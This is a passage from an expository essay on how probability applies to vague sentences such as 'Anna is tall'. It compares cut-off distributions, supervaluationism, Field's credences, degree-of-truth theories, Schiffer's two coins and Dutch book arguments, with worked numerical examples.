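A sentence can be true or false without having a probability strictly between 0 and 1. "17 is small" is true in every possible state of the world or in none, so by the axioms the proposition it expresses has probability 1 or 0. The same is true of "Anna is tall" once everyone knows that she is 190 cm. Someone who feels half sure must be unsure which proposition the sentence expresses. That doubt can have a probability only if the possible states differ in how people use words as well as in Anna's height.

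Even words with the same meaning can raise such doubts. Williamson discusses "furze" and "gorse", two names for one shrub. It is slightly vague when the shrub first evolved, and speakers cannot rule out that a tiny difference in use makes one name cover slightly earlier plants than the other. "All and only furze is gorse" means the same as "All and only furze is furze", but only the second seems definitely true, so a careful speaker might be slightly less than certain of the first.

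### A probability for each possible meaning

Cheeseman came to the subject from artificial intelligence. In the 1980s, researchers wanted programs to reason with words such as "young". Many thought that probability could not handle such words and turned to alternatives such as Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets (1965), to which things can belong by degrees. Some writers still use probability for uncertainty about truth and fuzzy logic for imprecision of meaning, as *On the evolution of the concept of probability as a mirror of the evolution of reason* (2026) does.

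*Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (Cheeseman, 1985) argues that alternatives to probability seemed necessary only because people thought of probabilities as frequencies. There is no obvious frequency with which a woman of 27 is young, but a person can still believe to some degree that she is. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) describes a vague category by a typical member, or prototype, and treats an object as belonging to the category to the degree that its features would be likely if it were a member.

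He also defined vagueness more simply as "uncertainty about meaning", which a probability distribution over possible meanings can represent. Dubois and Prade quote this definition in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a reply written in about 1988 and posted online in 2013, and apply it to "Mary is young". "Young" might mean up to 25, or up to 30, and each range has a probability of being the right one. The degree to which Mary counts as young is the total probability of the ranges that include her age. The probabilities could be one person's degrees of belief, or the proportions of people who would choose each range. When the ranges fit inside one another, as they do for "young" and "tall", the result is exactly a fuzzy set. Cheeseman and his opponents could therefore agree on the number for a single sentence and still disagree about what it measured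 and how to combine it with others.

Linguists and philosophers later built this idea into models of conversation. Lassiter (2009) treats vagueness as a probability distribution over precise languages that differ only in where the line between "tall" and "not tall" falls, such as 6 feet in one and 6 feet 1 inch in another. In a later version, each possible state pairs a way the world might be with a precise language the speaker might be using. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the pairs in which it is true.

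*Probabilistic approaches to vagueness and semantic competency* works through an example. Everyone knows that Jess is 188 cm tall. A listener gives these probabilities to five possible cut-offs for "tall":

| Cut-off | Probability | Is Jess tall? |
|---|---|---|
| 150 cm | 0.05 | yes |
| 160 cm | 0.15 | yes |
| 170 cm | 0.30 | yes |
| 180 cm | 0.40 | yes |
| 190 cm | 0.10 | no |

The probability that "Jess is tall" is true is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.9. Suppose someone who knows the local standard says "Jess is tall", and the listener believes it. That rules out the cut-off of 190 cm, and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.9 raises the probability of 180 cm from 0.40 to 0.44. The listener has learned something about how people there use "tall", but nothing about Jess.

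Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman later added a model of how speakers and listeners reason about each other, which helps explain why "tall" has different cut-offs for different groups. A listener can work out that the word would be nearly useless if almost everybody exceeded the cut-off, and nearly always false if almost nobody did.

### Anna's probability

The same method gives a probability that Anna is tall. Her height is equally likely to be anything from 180 to 200 cm. Assume also that every cut-off from 185 to 195 cm is equally likely, and that her height gives no information about the cut-off. There is a probability of 0.25 that she is over 195 cm, in which case she is tall whatever the cut-off. There is a probability of 0.5 that she is between 185 and 195 cm. In that case, her height and the cut-off are equally likely to be anywhere in the same ten centimetres, so the chance that she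 exceeds the cut-off is one half. Below 185 cm she is not tall on any cut-off. The total is

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Every height is either above a given cut-off or not above it, and none is both, so "Anna is tall or not tall" has probability 1 and "Anna is tall and not tall" has probability 0. The scout with two cut-offs broke the axioms, but uncertainty about the cut-off does not break them, as long as "tall" has the same cut-off throughout each possible state.

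Experiments bear on the theory's claim that "tall and not tall" has probability 0. In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier tested how people judge borderline cases and contradictions. They conclude that the results support truth-value gaps, and they reject the "vagueness as ignorance" account that Bonini and colleagues favoured after their own experiments in 1999.

Measuring Anna removes the doubt about her height but not the doubt about the cut-off. If she is h centimetres tall, with h between 185 and 195, the probability that she is tall is (h − 185)/10, which is 0.5 at 190 cm and 0.8 at 193 cm. If cut-offs near the middle of the range are more likely than those at the ends, the probability rises along an S-shaped curve, as in an illustration in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

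The model also deals well with what people learn from vague remarks, which caused difficulty for Braun and Sider. If a reliable speaker says that Anna is tall, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, raises the probability that she is over 195 cm from 0.25 to 0.5. It also raises the probability that the cut-off is below 190 cm from 0.5 to 0.625. If the speaker says that Richard, who is somewhere between 190 and 195 cm, is tall, the taller heights and the lower cut-offs become somewhat more likely, but nobody has to conclude that he is exactly 195 cm. If he turns out to be 193 cm, listeners rule out the cut-offs above 193 cm and retract nothing. MacFarlane's account has the same advantage, but it treats the cut-off as a plan for using the word rather than a fact about its meaning.

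The answer of 0.5 depends on treating all the cut-offs as equally likely. A listener who thought the lower cut-offs far more probable would get close to 0.75, and one who favoured the higher cut-offs would get close to 0.25. To defend 0.5, a listener needs evidence about how people in the league use "tall".

### What the uncertainty is about

Suppose someone says that a shop is 500 metres away. The speaker will think the remark was right if the distance turns out to be 500.001 metres, and wrong if it turns out to be 10 metres. For some distances in between, the speaker may not know whether the remark was right, even when told the exact distance. The speaker never had a precise range in mind. So when a listener assigns probabilities to the possible ranges, it is hard to see what fact the listener is uncertain about, or how anyone could check it.

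A probability distribution over exact meanings assumes that one of them is correct. *Probabilistic approaches to vagueness and semantic competency* compares this with rolling a die. If each face has a probability of one sixth, one of them must come up. Someone who thinks the die might land on an edge can add a seventh outcome, but it is unclear what one could add to a list of exact languages to represent a speaker who uses none of them. Lassiter accepts the consequence that any sentence with a probability is either true or false.

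Williamson thinks the community's usage fixes the boundary, and no individual speaker needs to have intended it. A follower of Cheeseman who adopts this view must also accept that millions of loose and inconsistent uses pick out an exact number of millimetres. Lassiter tries to make the claim easier to accept by supposing that the exact meaning belongs to a particular conversation, and that listeners only need to be sure enough of it for their purposes.

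Some of the uncertainty plainly concerns facts about the speaker. A person who points down the road and says "500 metres" probably means to be right within 50 metres or so, while a person holding a laser rangefinder probably means to be right within a metre or two. The listener can learn which by looking for the rangefinder or by asking. But there may be nothing to learn about finer distinctions, such as whether the speaker meant to allow an error of 50 metres or 51. This hardly matters for the shop, because a few metres either way seldom change the probability by much, but it matters a great deal for Anna, who has an even chance of falling within the disputed ten centimetres.

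*Probabilistic approaches to vagueness and semantic competency* suggests an account of "tall" without cut-offs, from the philosopher Peter Sutton. On this account, a person learns how often others call people of various heights tall, and this gives the probability that a competent speaker would call a man of a given height tall. In a made-up example, the probability is 0.2 for a man under 175 cm, 0.4 for a man between 175 and 185 cm, and 1 for a taller man. These probabilities are clearly about what speakers do, but the probability that someone would call Anna tall is not obviously the probability that she is tall. MacFarlane makes a similar point about the league's future choice of a cut-off.

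A sharp line also tends to reappear in rules for when a speaker may use a vague word. Suppose a speaker may call Anna tall only if the probability that she is tall is at least 0.8, a kind of rule that Lassiter tentatively considers. If the cut-off for "tall" is equally likely to be anywhere from 185 to 195 cm, the speaker may call her tall if she is 193 cm but not if she is 192.9 cm. People are no more aware of a sharp line there than of one between "tall" and "not tall". Sutton treats the probabilities as strengths of reasons for and against using a word, and argues that a sharp line is easier to accept where a speaker has to weigh such reasons and decide.

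A speaker can also be uncertain when no fact about the thing described is hidden. Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes an imaginary language with just two calls, a hoot and a yelp, which A uses to tell B about fruit trees. When A finds a tree, she has to make one of the calls, or B will not know about it. For some trees, either call is about equally likely to mislead B, and the choice is hard even though A is not ignorant of anything about the tree. It would be easier if she knew how B would take each call. This counts against the claim that a borderline case always involves an unknown fact about the object, and fits better with Cheeseman's approach, on which the doubt is about how people use and understand words.

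Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, argue that a speaker who is unsure of the facts can sometimes inform a listener better by saying "around" than by giving a range. "Around 40 people came" suggests that the speaker thinks 40 is likelier than 30 or 50, whereas "between 30 and 50 people came" does not. They say that the standard Bayesian model, in which the listener is unsure which exact meaning a word has, does not predict this effect. *Explaining vague language* (2024) defends the same approach and holds that the meaning of "tall" stays open even when the context is clear. It still applies Bayes' rule to a person's height and the open value together. The arithmetic looks much like Lassiter's, but a probability for a value that nobody has settled on needs an explanation that a probability for a height does not.

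MacFarlane's observation about the word "probably" also counts against treating an unknown cut-off just like an unknown height. If everybody knows that Anna is 193 cm tall, the model gives a probability of 0.8 that she is tall, but "Anna is probably tall" sounds as odd as it did for Miguel. A defender can say that "probably" usually signals doubt about the facts under discussion, so listeners would naturally take it to be about her height. That is plausible, but a defender who says it concedes that ordinary speakers distinguish doubt about a height from doubt about a cut-off.

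### Schiffer's two coins

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argues that belief about borderline cases doesn't follow the rules of probability. MacFarlane explains the argument with two fair coins that are about to be tossed. The probability that coin A lands heads is 0.5, and so is the probability that coin B lands tails. The tosses are independent, so the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

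Suppose that coin A is borderline shiny and coin B is borderline old, and that a person who has examined both half believes that A is shiny and half believes that B is old. It seems reasonable for this person also to half believe that A is shiny and B is old, even though multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25. The gap grows with the number of claims. If Harry is a borderline case of ten unrelated qualities, each with a probability of 0.5, the probability that he has all ten is about 0.001, yet someone might feel about as torn over the whole list as over any item on it.

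Schiffer concludes that there are two kinds of partial belief. Ordinary partial belief expresses uncertainty and follows the axioms of probability. Vagueness-related partial belief expresses ambivalence, in which someone is pulled toward both answers without thinking that one of them is definitely true. It follows different rules, under which belief in "p and q" equals the weaker of the beliefs in p and in q. For the two coins, this gives 0.5.

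These rules give implausible results when two claims use the same vague word. In an example that MacFarlane adapts from Rosanna Keefe, Tek is taller than Tim and both are borderline tall. Someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. By Schiffer's rules, this person should believe to degree 0.4 that both are tall, and to the same degree that Tim is tall and Tek is not, even though Tek is taller. A probability distribution over cut-offs sensibly gives a probability of 0.4 that both are tall and 0 that only Tim is, because Tek exceeds any cut-off that Tim exceeds.

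MacFarlane finds another fault in Schiffer's theory, which arises when a person is both unsure of the facts and ambivalent. Schiffer requires a person's ordinary and vagueness-related degrees of belief in a claim and in its denial, four in all, to add up to 1. In MacFarlane's example, a person is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and Schiffer's methods give a total of 0.97 for the claim that Frank is bald and Mary is tall. MacFarlane still thinks the distinction between uncertainty and ambivalence is compelling and needs better rules.

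Someone who puts probabilities on meanings can also question whether the coin judgements are independent, because a person with generous standards for "shiny" may also have generous standards for "old". If the two always went together, the probability that A is shiny and B is old would be 0.5, and a partial connection would give a number between 0.25 and 0.5. This explains only some of the intuition, since one can stipulate that the standards are unconnected and still feel half inclined to accept the combined claim. The defender then has to say that the feeling reflects something other than probability, such as how well the description fits the coins, which is closer to a degree of truth.

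### Two kinds of doubt in one number

On this view, any meaningful vague sentence can have a probability if someone can weigh its possible meanings. Even "Wheat will be expensive this summer" can have one, though the strict view rejects that sentence until someone specifies a price. But the resulting number mixes doubt about the world with doubt about language. One fan may know that Anna is exactly 190 cm tall but have no idea where between 185 and 195 cm the cut-off for "tall" lies. Another may know that the cut-off is 190 cm but not know her height. Both say that she is tall with probability 0.5. Measuring Anna would settle the question only for the second fan, and a league ruling on what counts as tall would settle it only for the first.

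## The view that borderline sentences need other truth-values or other probabilities

The fan who knows that Anna is 190 cm tall and the fan who knows only the cut-off for "tall" both give a probability of 0.5 that she is tall. Some philosophers think these fans should not give the same answer, because there is no hidden cut-off for the first fan to be unsure about. At 190 cm, they say, "Anna is tall" is neither simply true nor simply false. Supervaluationists say such a sentence has no truth-value, and degree theorists say it is true to some degree. On either view, the sentence needs a different kind of probability, or one that obeys different rules.

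### Truth on every sharpening

The philosopher Kit Fine gave supervaluationism its classic form for vague language in 1975. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. If Anna is 190 cm, "Anna is tall" is therefore neither true nor false. As before, a word keeps the same cut-off throughout a sentence.

Braun and Sider use the same test as supervaluationists but call a sentence that passes it only approximately true. Supervaluationists call it true, so on their view people who say that snow is white are telling the truth.

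If Anna is 190 cm, "Anna is tall or Anna is not tall" is true because every cut-off makes one half of it true, even though neither half is true by itself. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, describes a colour swatch on the border between red and orange, and notes that many people doubt even that it is either red or not red. The heap paradox raises a similar difficulty. "Some single grain turns a pile that is not a heap into a heap" is true wherever the line is drawn, but it is not true of any particular grain. Supervaluationists can say that the sentence means only that any exact use of "heap" would draw a line, but most listeners would take it to mean that a line already exists.

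On this theory, the lower probability that Anna is tall is 0.25, because she is tall on every sharpening if her height is over 195 cm, which has probability 5/20. The upper probability is 0.75, because she is tall on at least one sharpening if she is over 185 cm, which has probability 15/20. The lower probability that she is not tall is also 0.25, the probability that she is under 185 cm. The two lower probabilities add up to 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is the probability that she is a borderline case. "Tall or not tall" is true on every sharpening at every height, so its lower and upper probabilities are both still 1. For "tall and not tall", both are 0.

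*Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* (Lawry, 2014) illustrates lower and upper probabilities with a witness who testifies that a robber was short. If he is clearly tall, she could be charged with perjury. If his height is borderline, her statement is not clearly true, but nobody would accuse her of lying. The lower probability is the probability that her statement is clearly true, and the upper probability is the probability that she can make it without blame.

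Lower and upper probabilities distinguish the two fans. The fan who knows that Anna is 190 cm gets a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, while the fan who knows that the league has settled on a cut-off of 190 cm gets 0.5 for both.

Bradley (2016), in *Vague Chance?*, applies the same idea to physical chances. An urn holds seventy marbles, of which ten are clearly red, twenty are clearly orange and forty are borderline cases of both. The chance of drawing a red marble is at least 1/7 and at most 5/7. In a second urn of seventy marbles, twenty are green, so the chance of drawing green is 2/7. Drawing red from the first urn is more likely than drawing green from the second on some sharpenings of "red" and less likely on others, so a supervaluationist can say that neither is more likely, whereas giving each event a single number would always rank them.

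Drawing marbles thousands of times would not settle the matter, because whoever records the results has to decide what to write down for a borderline marble. If they count only clearly red and clearly orange marbles, the frequencies of red and orange will add up to about 3/7, although every marble is red or orange.

### Five conditions and what happens without them

The rule that truth requires every sharpening to agree may look arbitrary, since a majority might seem enough. List and colleagues show that it follows from five conditions. They treat each sharpening as a judge who calls every sentence true or false without contradiction, and they ask how to combine the verdicts of at least two such judges into one overall verdict. The conditions are:

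- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for any combination of verdicts the judges may give.
- **Consequence-closed truth:** whatever follows logically from overall truths is also an overall truth.
- **Global unanimity preservation:** if the judges agree about every sentence, their verdicts become the overall verdicts.
- **Sentence-wise independence:** the overall verdict on a sentence depends only on the judges' verdicts on that sentence.
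- **Sensitivity:** each judge makes a difference in at least one possible case.

Supervaluationism is the only method that meets all five conditions. Call a group of judges sufficient if a sentence is true overall whenever exactly those judges accept it. Suppose the judges who accept S form one sufficient group and those who accept R form another. Then S and R are both true overall, so "S and R" must be too. Only the judges in both groups accept "S and R", so the overlap must also be sufficient. Repeating this step gives a smallest sufficient group, and judges outside it never make a difference. The sensitivity condition rules out such judges, so the smallest sufficient group contains everybody.

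Someone who rejects supervaluationism therefore has to give up at least one condition. Williamson gives up sensitivity. List and colleagues prove that if every sentence must also be either true or false, one judge's verdicts always become the overall verdicts. They call this a dictatorship, and it matches Williamson's view that one cut-off is correct even though nobody can know which. The proof requires a finite number of sharpenings. If every point between 185 and 195 cm is a possible cut-off, there are infinitely many sharpenings, and the conditions no longer imply a dictatorship. The result for supervaluationism holds whether the number of sharpenings is finite or infinite.

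Without independence, the verdict on a complex sentence can depend on the verdicts on its parts. One such method leads to the three-valued logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene, in which "Anna is tall or not tall" is neither true nor false when neither of its parts is true or false. People who share the doubt about the colour swatch may prefer this logic.

Majority rule can work if the domain is restricted. If "tall" is the only vague word, the sharpenings line up from the lowest cut-off to the highest, and the majority always agrees with the middle one. Anna would then be tall if she is over 190 cm, which has probability 0.5. With two vague words, the majority's verdicts can be inconsistent. Suppose one of three judges calls Anna both tall and experienced, another calls her only tall, and the third calls her only experienced. Two of the three then call her tall and two call her experienced,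 but two deny that she is both.

If the logical consequences of overall truths need not be overall truths themselves, a method can require a large majority instead of unanimity. A related theory, subvaluationism, replaces the condition on consequences with its mirror image for untruth. It counts a sentence as true if at least one sharpening makes it true, so at 190 cm "Anna is tall" is both true and false. Dropping global unanimity preservation leads only to methods that List and colleagues consider uninteresting, such as one that ignores the judges.

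The theorem shows what critics of supervaluationism have to reject, but not that they are wrong to reject it. Independence is probably the condition most open to dispute, since many people expect the truth of "S or R" to depend on the truth of S and of R. The theorem also covers only methods that classify each sentence as true, false, neither or both, so it does not count against theories on which a sentence can be 0.7 true.

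### Low credence in a claim and in its denial

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the American philosopher Hartry Field (2000) asks how someone should think about a question that has no determinate answer. He starts with an argument that he associates with Williamson. According to this argument, Joe is either rich or not rich. If he is rich, that is a determinate fact, and if he is not, that is a determinate fact too. So there is a determinate fact either way.

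Field accepts that Joe is rich or not rich, but denies that the other two premises hold in borderline cases, because calling Joe "determinately rich" says more than calling him "rich". He has to explain what "determinately" adds. It would be circular to define a determinately true sentence as one that is true on every admissible sharpening, because an admissible sharpening is one that respects the determinate cases. Field instead explains the word by describing the credences of a person who regards a question as indeterminate.

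He starts with an ordinary probability function P and defines the person's credence Q by

Q(S) = P(determinately S).

Field uses P only to calculate Q and does not suppose that P describes anything in the person's mind. Before anyone measures Anna, Q is 0.25 for "Anna is tall", 0.25 for "Anna is not tall" and 1 for "Anna is tall or not tall". The more probable it is that she is a borderline case, the further the sum of the first two falls below 1. If everyone knows that she is 190 cm, the first two are both 0, and the credence that she is tall or not tall is still 1.

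Field distinguishes questions that have no answer from questions whose answer nobody can discover. Physicists think that some details of the inside of a black hole are impossible to discover, but a person can still give credence 0.5 to a claim about them and 0.5 to its denial. Field thinks that doubt about whether Joe is rich is different, and he calls Williamson's position "beyond belief". He points out that science has relied on the same distinction. The physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that nobody could find out which distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to find.

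Field also applies the idea to words in scientific theories. People before Newton said that one thing was heavier than another without distinguishing mass from weight. Suppose a 3 kg stone lies on the Moon and a 1 kg stone lies on the Earth. The first has more mass but weighs about half as much. Field thinks there is no determinate fact about whether the first stone is heavier in the old sense. On his account, someone who sees this should have little credence that it is and little credence that it is not.

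His credences also block the argument about Joe. In Anna's case, the conclusion that she is determinately tall or determinately not tall gets credence 0.5, and so do the two "if" premises taken together. A person can therefore accept the argument's logic but doubt its conclusion, because they also doubt its premises.

Q breaks the ordinary rule for adding probabilities. For two sentences A and B, it satisfies only

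Q(A or B) ≥ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B),

where an ordinary probability would have an equals sign. The American statistician Glenn Shafer had already developed a theory of belief functions that obey this inequality and its extensions to more sentences, for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

Field's proposal has the odd consequence that someone who knows Anna is 190 cm should have credence 0 that she is tall, the same credence they should have for a player of 160 cm. The two cases differ only in the credence that the player is *not* tall, which is 0 for Anna and 1 for the shorter player. Schiffer thinks that people are ambivalent about borderline cases and half believe each side. A defender of Field has to say that this ambivalence is not a degree of belief. Another option is to use the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75 as the person's credence. Williams notes that the same formal theory can support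 either low credence or imprecise credence.

### Truth by degrees

Degree theories replace the gap between true and false with a scale from 0 to 1. Zadeh's fuzzy sets let Anna belong to the set of tall players to degree 0.8, and one can read this as the degree to which "Anna is tall" is true. The Australian philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith connects such degrees with belief. He holds that a person's credence in a sentence should be its expected degree of truth:

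credence(S) = Σ P(w) × degree of truth of S in w,

where the sum runs over the possible states w. If every degree is 0 or 1, the formula adds up the probabilities of the states in which S is true, and so gives an ordinary probability.

Suppose the degree to which Anna is tall rises evenly from 0 at 185 cm to 1 at 195 cm. The degree is 1 above 195 cm and averages 0.5 between 185 and 195 cm, so her expected degree of truth is

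0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Cheeseman's method also gives 0.8 at a height of 193 cm, but he interprets this as the probability that an unknown cut-off is below 193 cm. Smith interprets it as the degree to which the sentence is true, which doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

The two theories differ over combined sentences. Under the usual rules, "not S" is true to degree 1 minus that of S, "S and R" takes the smaller of the two degrees, and "S or R" takes the larger. At 190 cm, "tall" and "not tall" are both half true, and so is "tall and not tall". The smaller degree averages 0.25 over heights from 185 to 195 cm. Before anyone measures Anna, the credence that her height is in that range is 0.5, so the credence that she is tall and not tall is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The credence that she is tall or not tall is 0.875.

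These two numbers add up to 1, as do the credences for "tall" and "not tall", so a version of the addition rule still holds. But "tall or not tall", a truth of classical logic, no longer has probability 1. Bradley describes two responses. One is to adopt a weaker logic in which that sentence is not a logical truth, and then the numbers still obey the probability axioms for that logic. The other, which Smith takes, is to keep classical logic and give up the rule that every logical truth has probability 1.

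The minimum rule has other strange results. If each of the forty borderline marbles in Bradley's urn is red to degree 0.5 and orange to degree 0.5, the rule gives a 2/7 chance of drawing a marble that is both red and orange, although the two colours should exclude each other. Or suppose two players are both tall to degree 0.5, but one is clearly experienced and the other is experienced only to degree 0.5. The rule makes "tall and experienced" half true of both, though the first player fits the description better.

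The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids these results by making degrees of truth obey the rules of probability. In her theory, the degree of "S and R" is the degree of S multiplied by the degree R would have if one counted S as true. If one counts Anna as tall, "Anna is not tall" has degree 0, so "tall and not tall" has degree 0 at every height, and its expected value is also 0. "Tall or not tall" has degree 1. For the two players, if experience has nothing to do with height, the rule gives 0.5 to the clearly experienced player and 0.25 to the other.

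A drawback is that the degrees of two sentences no longer determine the degree of their combination. Two half-true sentences are half true together if both say that Anna is tall, but not true at all together if one denies the other. This seems to fit how people reason about vague words. It also makes Edgington's arithmetic very close to that of Lassiter, who assigns probabilities to cut-offs, although in Edgington's theory no cut-off is the correct one.

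### The charge of false precision

Degree theories replace one sharp line with infinitely many exact degrees of truth. *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (Marra 2013) quotes the philosopher Michael Tye, who complained that these theories put "the most incredible and refined precision" in place of vagueness. Rosanna Keefe asked what could settle that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321.

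Marra thinks the complaint combines two separate problems. The first concerns logic, which gives rules for reasoning with degrees but does not assign degrees to particular sentences. The statement that Marra is tall to degree 0.7 is an extra assumption about the world, so using a logic of degrees does not by itself commit anyone to such numbers. The second problem is what could make 0.7 the right degree and 0.69 the wrong one. Marra accepts that every degree theory needs an answer to this, but does not offer one.

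Expected truth is an average, so an error of up to 0.001 in the degrees of truth changes the credence by at most 0.001. The shape of the curve that relates height to degree of truth matters much more. If the degree reached 1 at 190 cm instead of 195 cm, the credence that Anna is tall would be 0.625, and if it began to rise only at 190 cm, the credence would be 0.375. Some curves would bring it close to 0.25 or 0.75. The way people talk about the league's players does not obviously favor the straight line that gives 0.5.

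Smith answers that usage leaves many assignments of degrees equally acceptable, so no single one is correct. Williams, in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, a review of Smith's book, objects to the book's background assumption that facts about meaning consist in a language having intended models, which are formal assignments of meanings to its words. Standard textbooks on the meaning of natural languages do not mention intended models. But the basic reply does not depend on that assumption. A degree theorist can refuse to choose among reasonable curves and report the range of credences they give. For Anna, this leads back towards a lower and an upper probability, so the theory loses the single number that made it attractive.

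Supervaluationists face the same objection, because their numbers depend on where the borderline cases begin and end. If the highest acceptable cut-off could be anything from 194 to 196 cm, the lower probability that Anna is tall could be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. Field expects this kind of vagueness. He allows that a person may be neither definitely rich, nor definitely not rich, nor definitely a borderline case, and that no set of credences is uniquely right.

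### Do people accept "tall and not tall"?

Supervaluationism, Edgington's rules and probabilities over cut-offs all treat "tall and not tall" as false or give it the value 0, but the minimum rule makes it half true of someone 190 cm tall. Experiments have therefore tested whether people accept such contradictions.

In a 2011 study, Alxatib and Pelletier showed people a picture of five men of different heights and asked about each man whether he was tall, not tall, both or neither. Many participants accepted "tall and not tall" for a man of middling height, but few did for the tallest or shortest man. Some of those who accepted it had rejected both "He is tall" and "He is not tall". The minimum rule cannot explain these answers, since it never makes a combined sentence truer than either part.

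David Ripley's experiment, also published in 2011, used distance instead of height. As Lawry reports, Ripley showed participants a circle and a square at various distances apart and asked how far they agreed with sentences such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". Lawry calls the results somewhat inconclusive, but they suggest that people are more willing to accept such contradictions in borderline cases.

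Most of the theories have trouble explaining these answers. Even subvaluationism, which makes "tall" and "not tall" both true at 190 cm, does not make the sentence "tall and not tall" true, because no single cut-off makes it true. Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people switch between a strict sense of "tall", true of a man only if he counts as tall on every acceptable cut-off, and a generous sense, which requires only one such cut-off. In the strict sense a man of middling height is neither tall nor not tall, and in the generous sense he is both.

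Participants may also have understood the sentence as "tall in a way, and in a way not", which is not a contradiction. If so, their answers show how people describe borderline cases, not whether a contradiction can be partly true. The studies are better evidence against the claim that people treat a borderline case as an ordinary question with an unknown answer, because someone who doesn't know whether a coin landed heads doesn't say that it both did and didn't.

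### What betting arguments prove

Bruno de Finetti's argument for the probability axioms assumes that credences are fair prices for bets. Someone with credence 0.6 in a sentence regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. If her credences break the axioms, a bookmaker can trade with her, at prices she considers fair, a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. The scout who gave 0.75 to "Anna is tall" and 0.75 to "Anna is not tall" would pay $1.50 for two bets, one on each sentence. If exactly one of them pays a dollar, the scout loses 50 cents whatever Anna's height.

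The Dutch book argument assumes that either a bet on "Anna is tall" or a bet on "Anna is not tall" must win. If Anna is a borderline case at 190 cm, it is unclear what the bookmaker should pay. Paris's *A note on the Dutch Book method* (2001) extends the argument to several non-classical logics. *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books* (Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński 2022) states a general version for languages with finitely many basic sentences, in which a person avoids a Dutch book exactly when her credences are a weighted average of the payouts in the possible cases.

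The payout on a borderline case determines which credences are safe. If bets on "tall" and "not tall" both pay nothing, the two credences can add up to anything from 0 to 1. If each pays half, they must add up to exactly 1. If each pays in full, they can add up to anything from 1 to 2, so the scout's credences of 0.75 and 0.75 are safe.

Unlike these limits, the table uses the probabilities of Anna's different heights. In the table, every height from 185 to 195 cm is borderline.

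| Payout on a one-dollar bet if Anna is borderline | Fair price for "tall" | Fair price for "not tall" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half a dollar | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One dollar | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The price of the bet, as a refund | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first row gives Field's credences, the second gives Smith's, and the third gives the upper probabilities. The refund is like a conditional promise whose condition fails. In Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, a speaker who says "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" has made no commitment if it stays dry. With a refund, 0.50 is the probability that Anna is tall given that she is not a borderline case. If everyone knows she is 190 cm, the bookmaker will refund any price, so the bet cannot be used to measure anyone's credence.

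De Finetti also assumed that a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price. Lawry notes that the statistician Peter Walley dropped this assumption and arrived at lower and upper probabilities. A cautious scout who does not know how the bookmaker will treat a borderline case should pay at most 0.25 for a bet on "Anna is tall" and sell one for no less than 0.75.

Gil Sanchez and colleagues doubt that the extended argument shows anything about rationality. They imagine a bet that pays 12 if a sentence is true, 6 if it is half true and nothing if it is false. According to the usual argument, someone with credence 1/3 in the sentence should regard 4 as a fair price. But the expected payout depends on the probability that the sentence is half true, which cannot be read off a single credence. Unless she already regards her credence as an expected payout, she has no reason to accept the price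 and need not worry about a sure loss at that price.

They propose that a person should have a separate credence for each truth-value a sentence might have. For "Anna is tall", using the same band, these are 0.25 for true, 0.5 for borderline and 0.25 for false. Two people who share these credences can still disagree about the price of a bet on the sentence if they have different expectations about how the bookmaker will treat borderline cases. They would stop disagreeing if they learned the bookmaker's rule, even though they would learn nothing new about Anna.

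## The view that we believe models more or less, not sentences

Two people can agree on how likely Anna is to be any given height and still disagree about what a bet on "Anna is tall" is worth. Those probabilities contain what they know about her height, and the sentence only roughly summarizes them. Some writers conclude that a sentence is the wrong thing to have a degree of belief in. They think that people believe models, meaning pictures or mathematical structures that represent part of the world, and that a model can be closer to or further from the truth without being exactly true.

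### Good enough for a general

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher Austin asks whether it is true that France is hexagonal. He replies that the sentence is "good enough for a top-ranking general, perhaps, but not for a geographer". If someone insists that it must be true or false, he answers only that it is a rough description, and he thinks that settles how it relates to France.

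Austin treats "Lord Raglan won the battle of Alma" in the same way. Ordinary soldiers largely won that battle, and some of Raglan's orders never reached his subordinates. The sentence will do for a school book but not for historical research. Austin concludes that we use "true" and "false" to assess whether something was the right thing to say, given the facts, the audience and the purpose. He distinguishes this from the pragmatist idea that the truth is whatever works.

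"Hexagonal" differs from "tall" because it has an exact meaning in geometry. The sentence about France is certainly false in that sense, with probability 0, but certainly true in a sense loose enough for the general, with probability 1. A new survey of the borders would change neither number, so probability cannot measure how good a description the sentence is. That depends on how far the outline departs from a hexagon and whether the difference matters to the person asking.

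### Water in the refrigerator

In *purpose of meaning*, from Meaningness, David Chapman retells a story from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a friend says yes. The first person looks, finds none and asks where it is. The friend says, "In the cells of the eggplant."

If the first person is thirsty, the answer is useless. But in a biochemistry laboratory, it is a helpful warning to someone who wants to store a chemical that traces of moisture would spoil. It could even help a thirsty person lost in the desert who finds an eggplant growing in an abandoned refrigerator.

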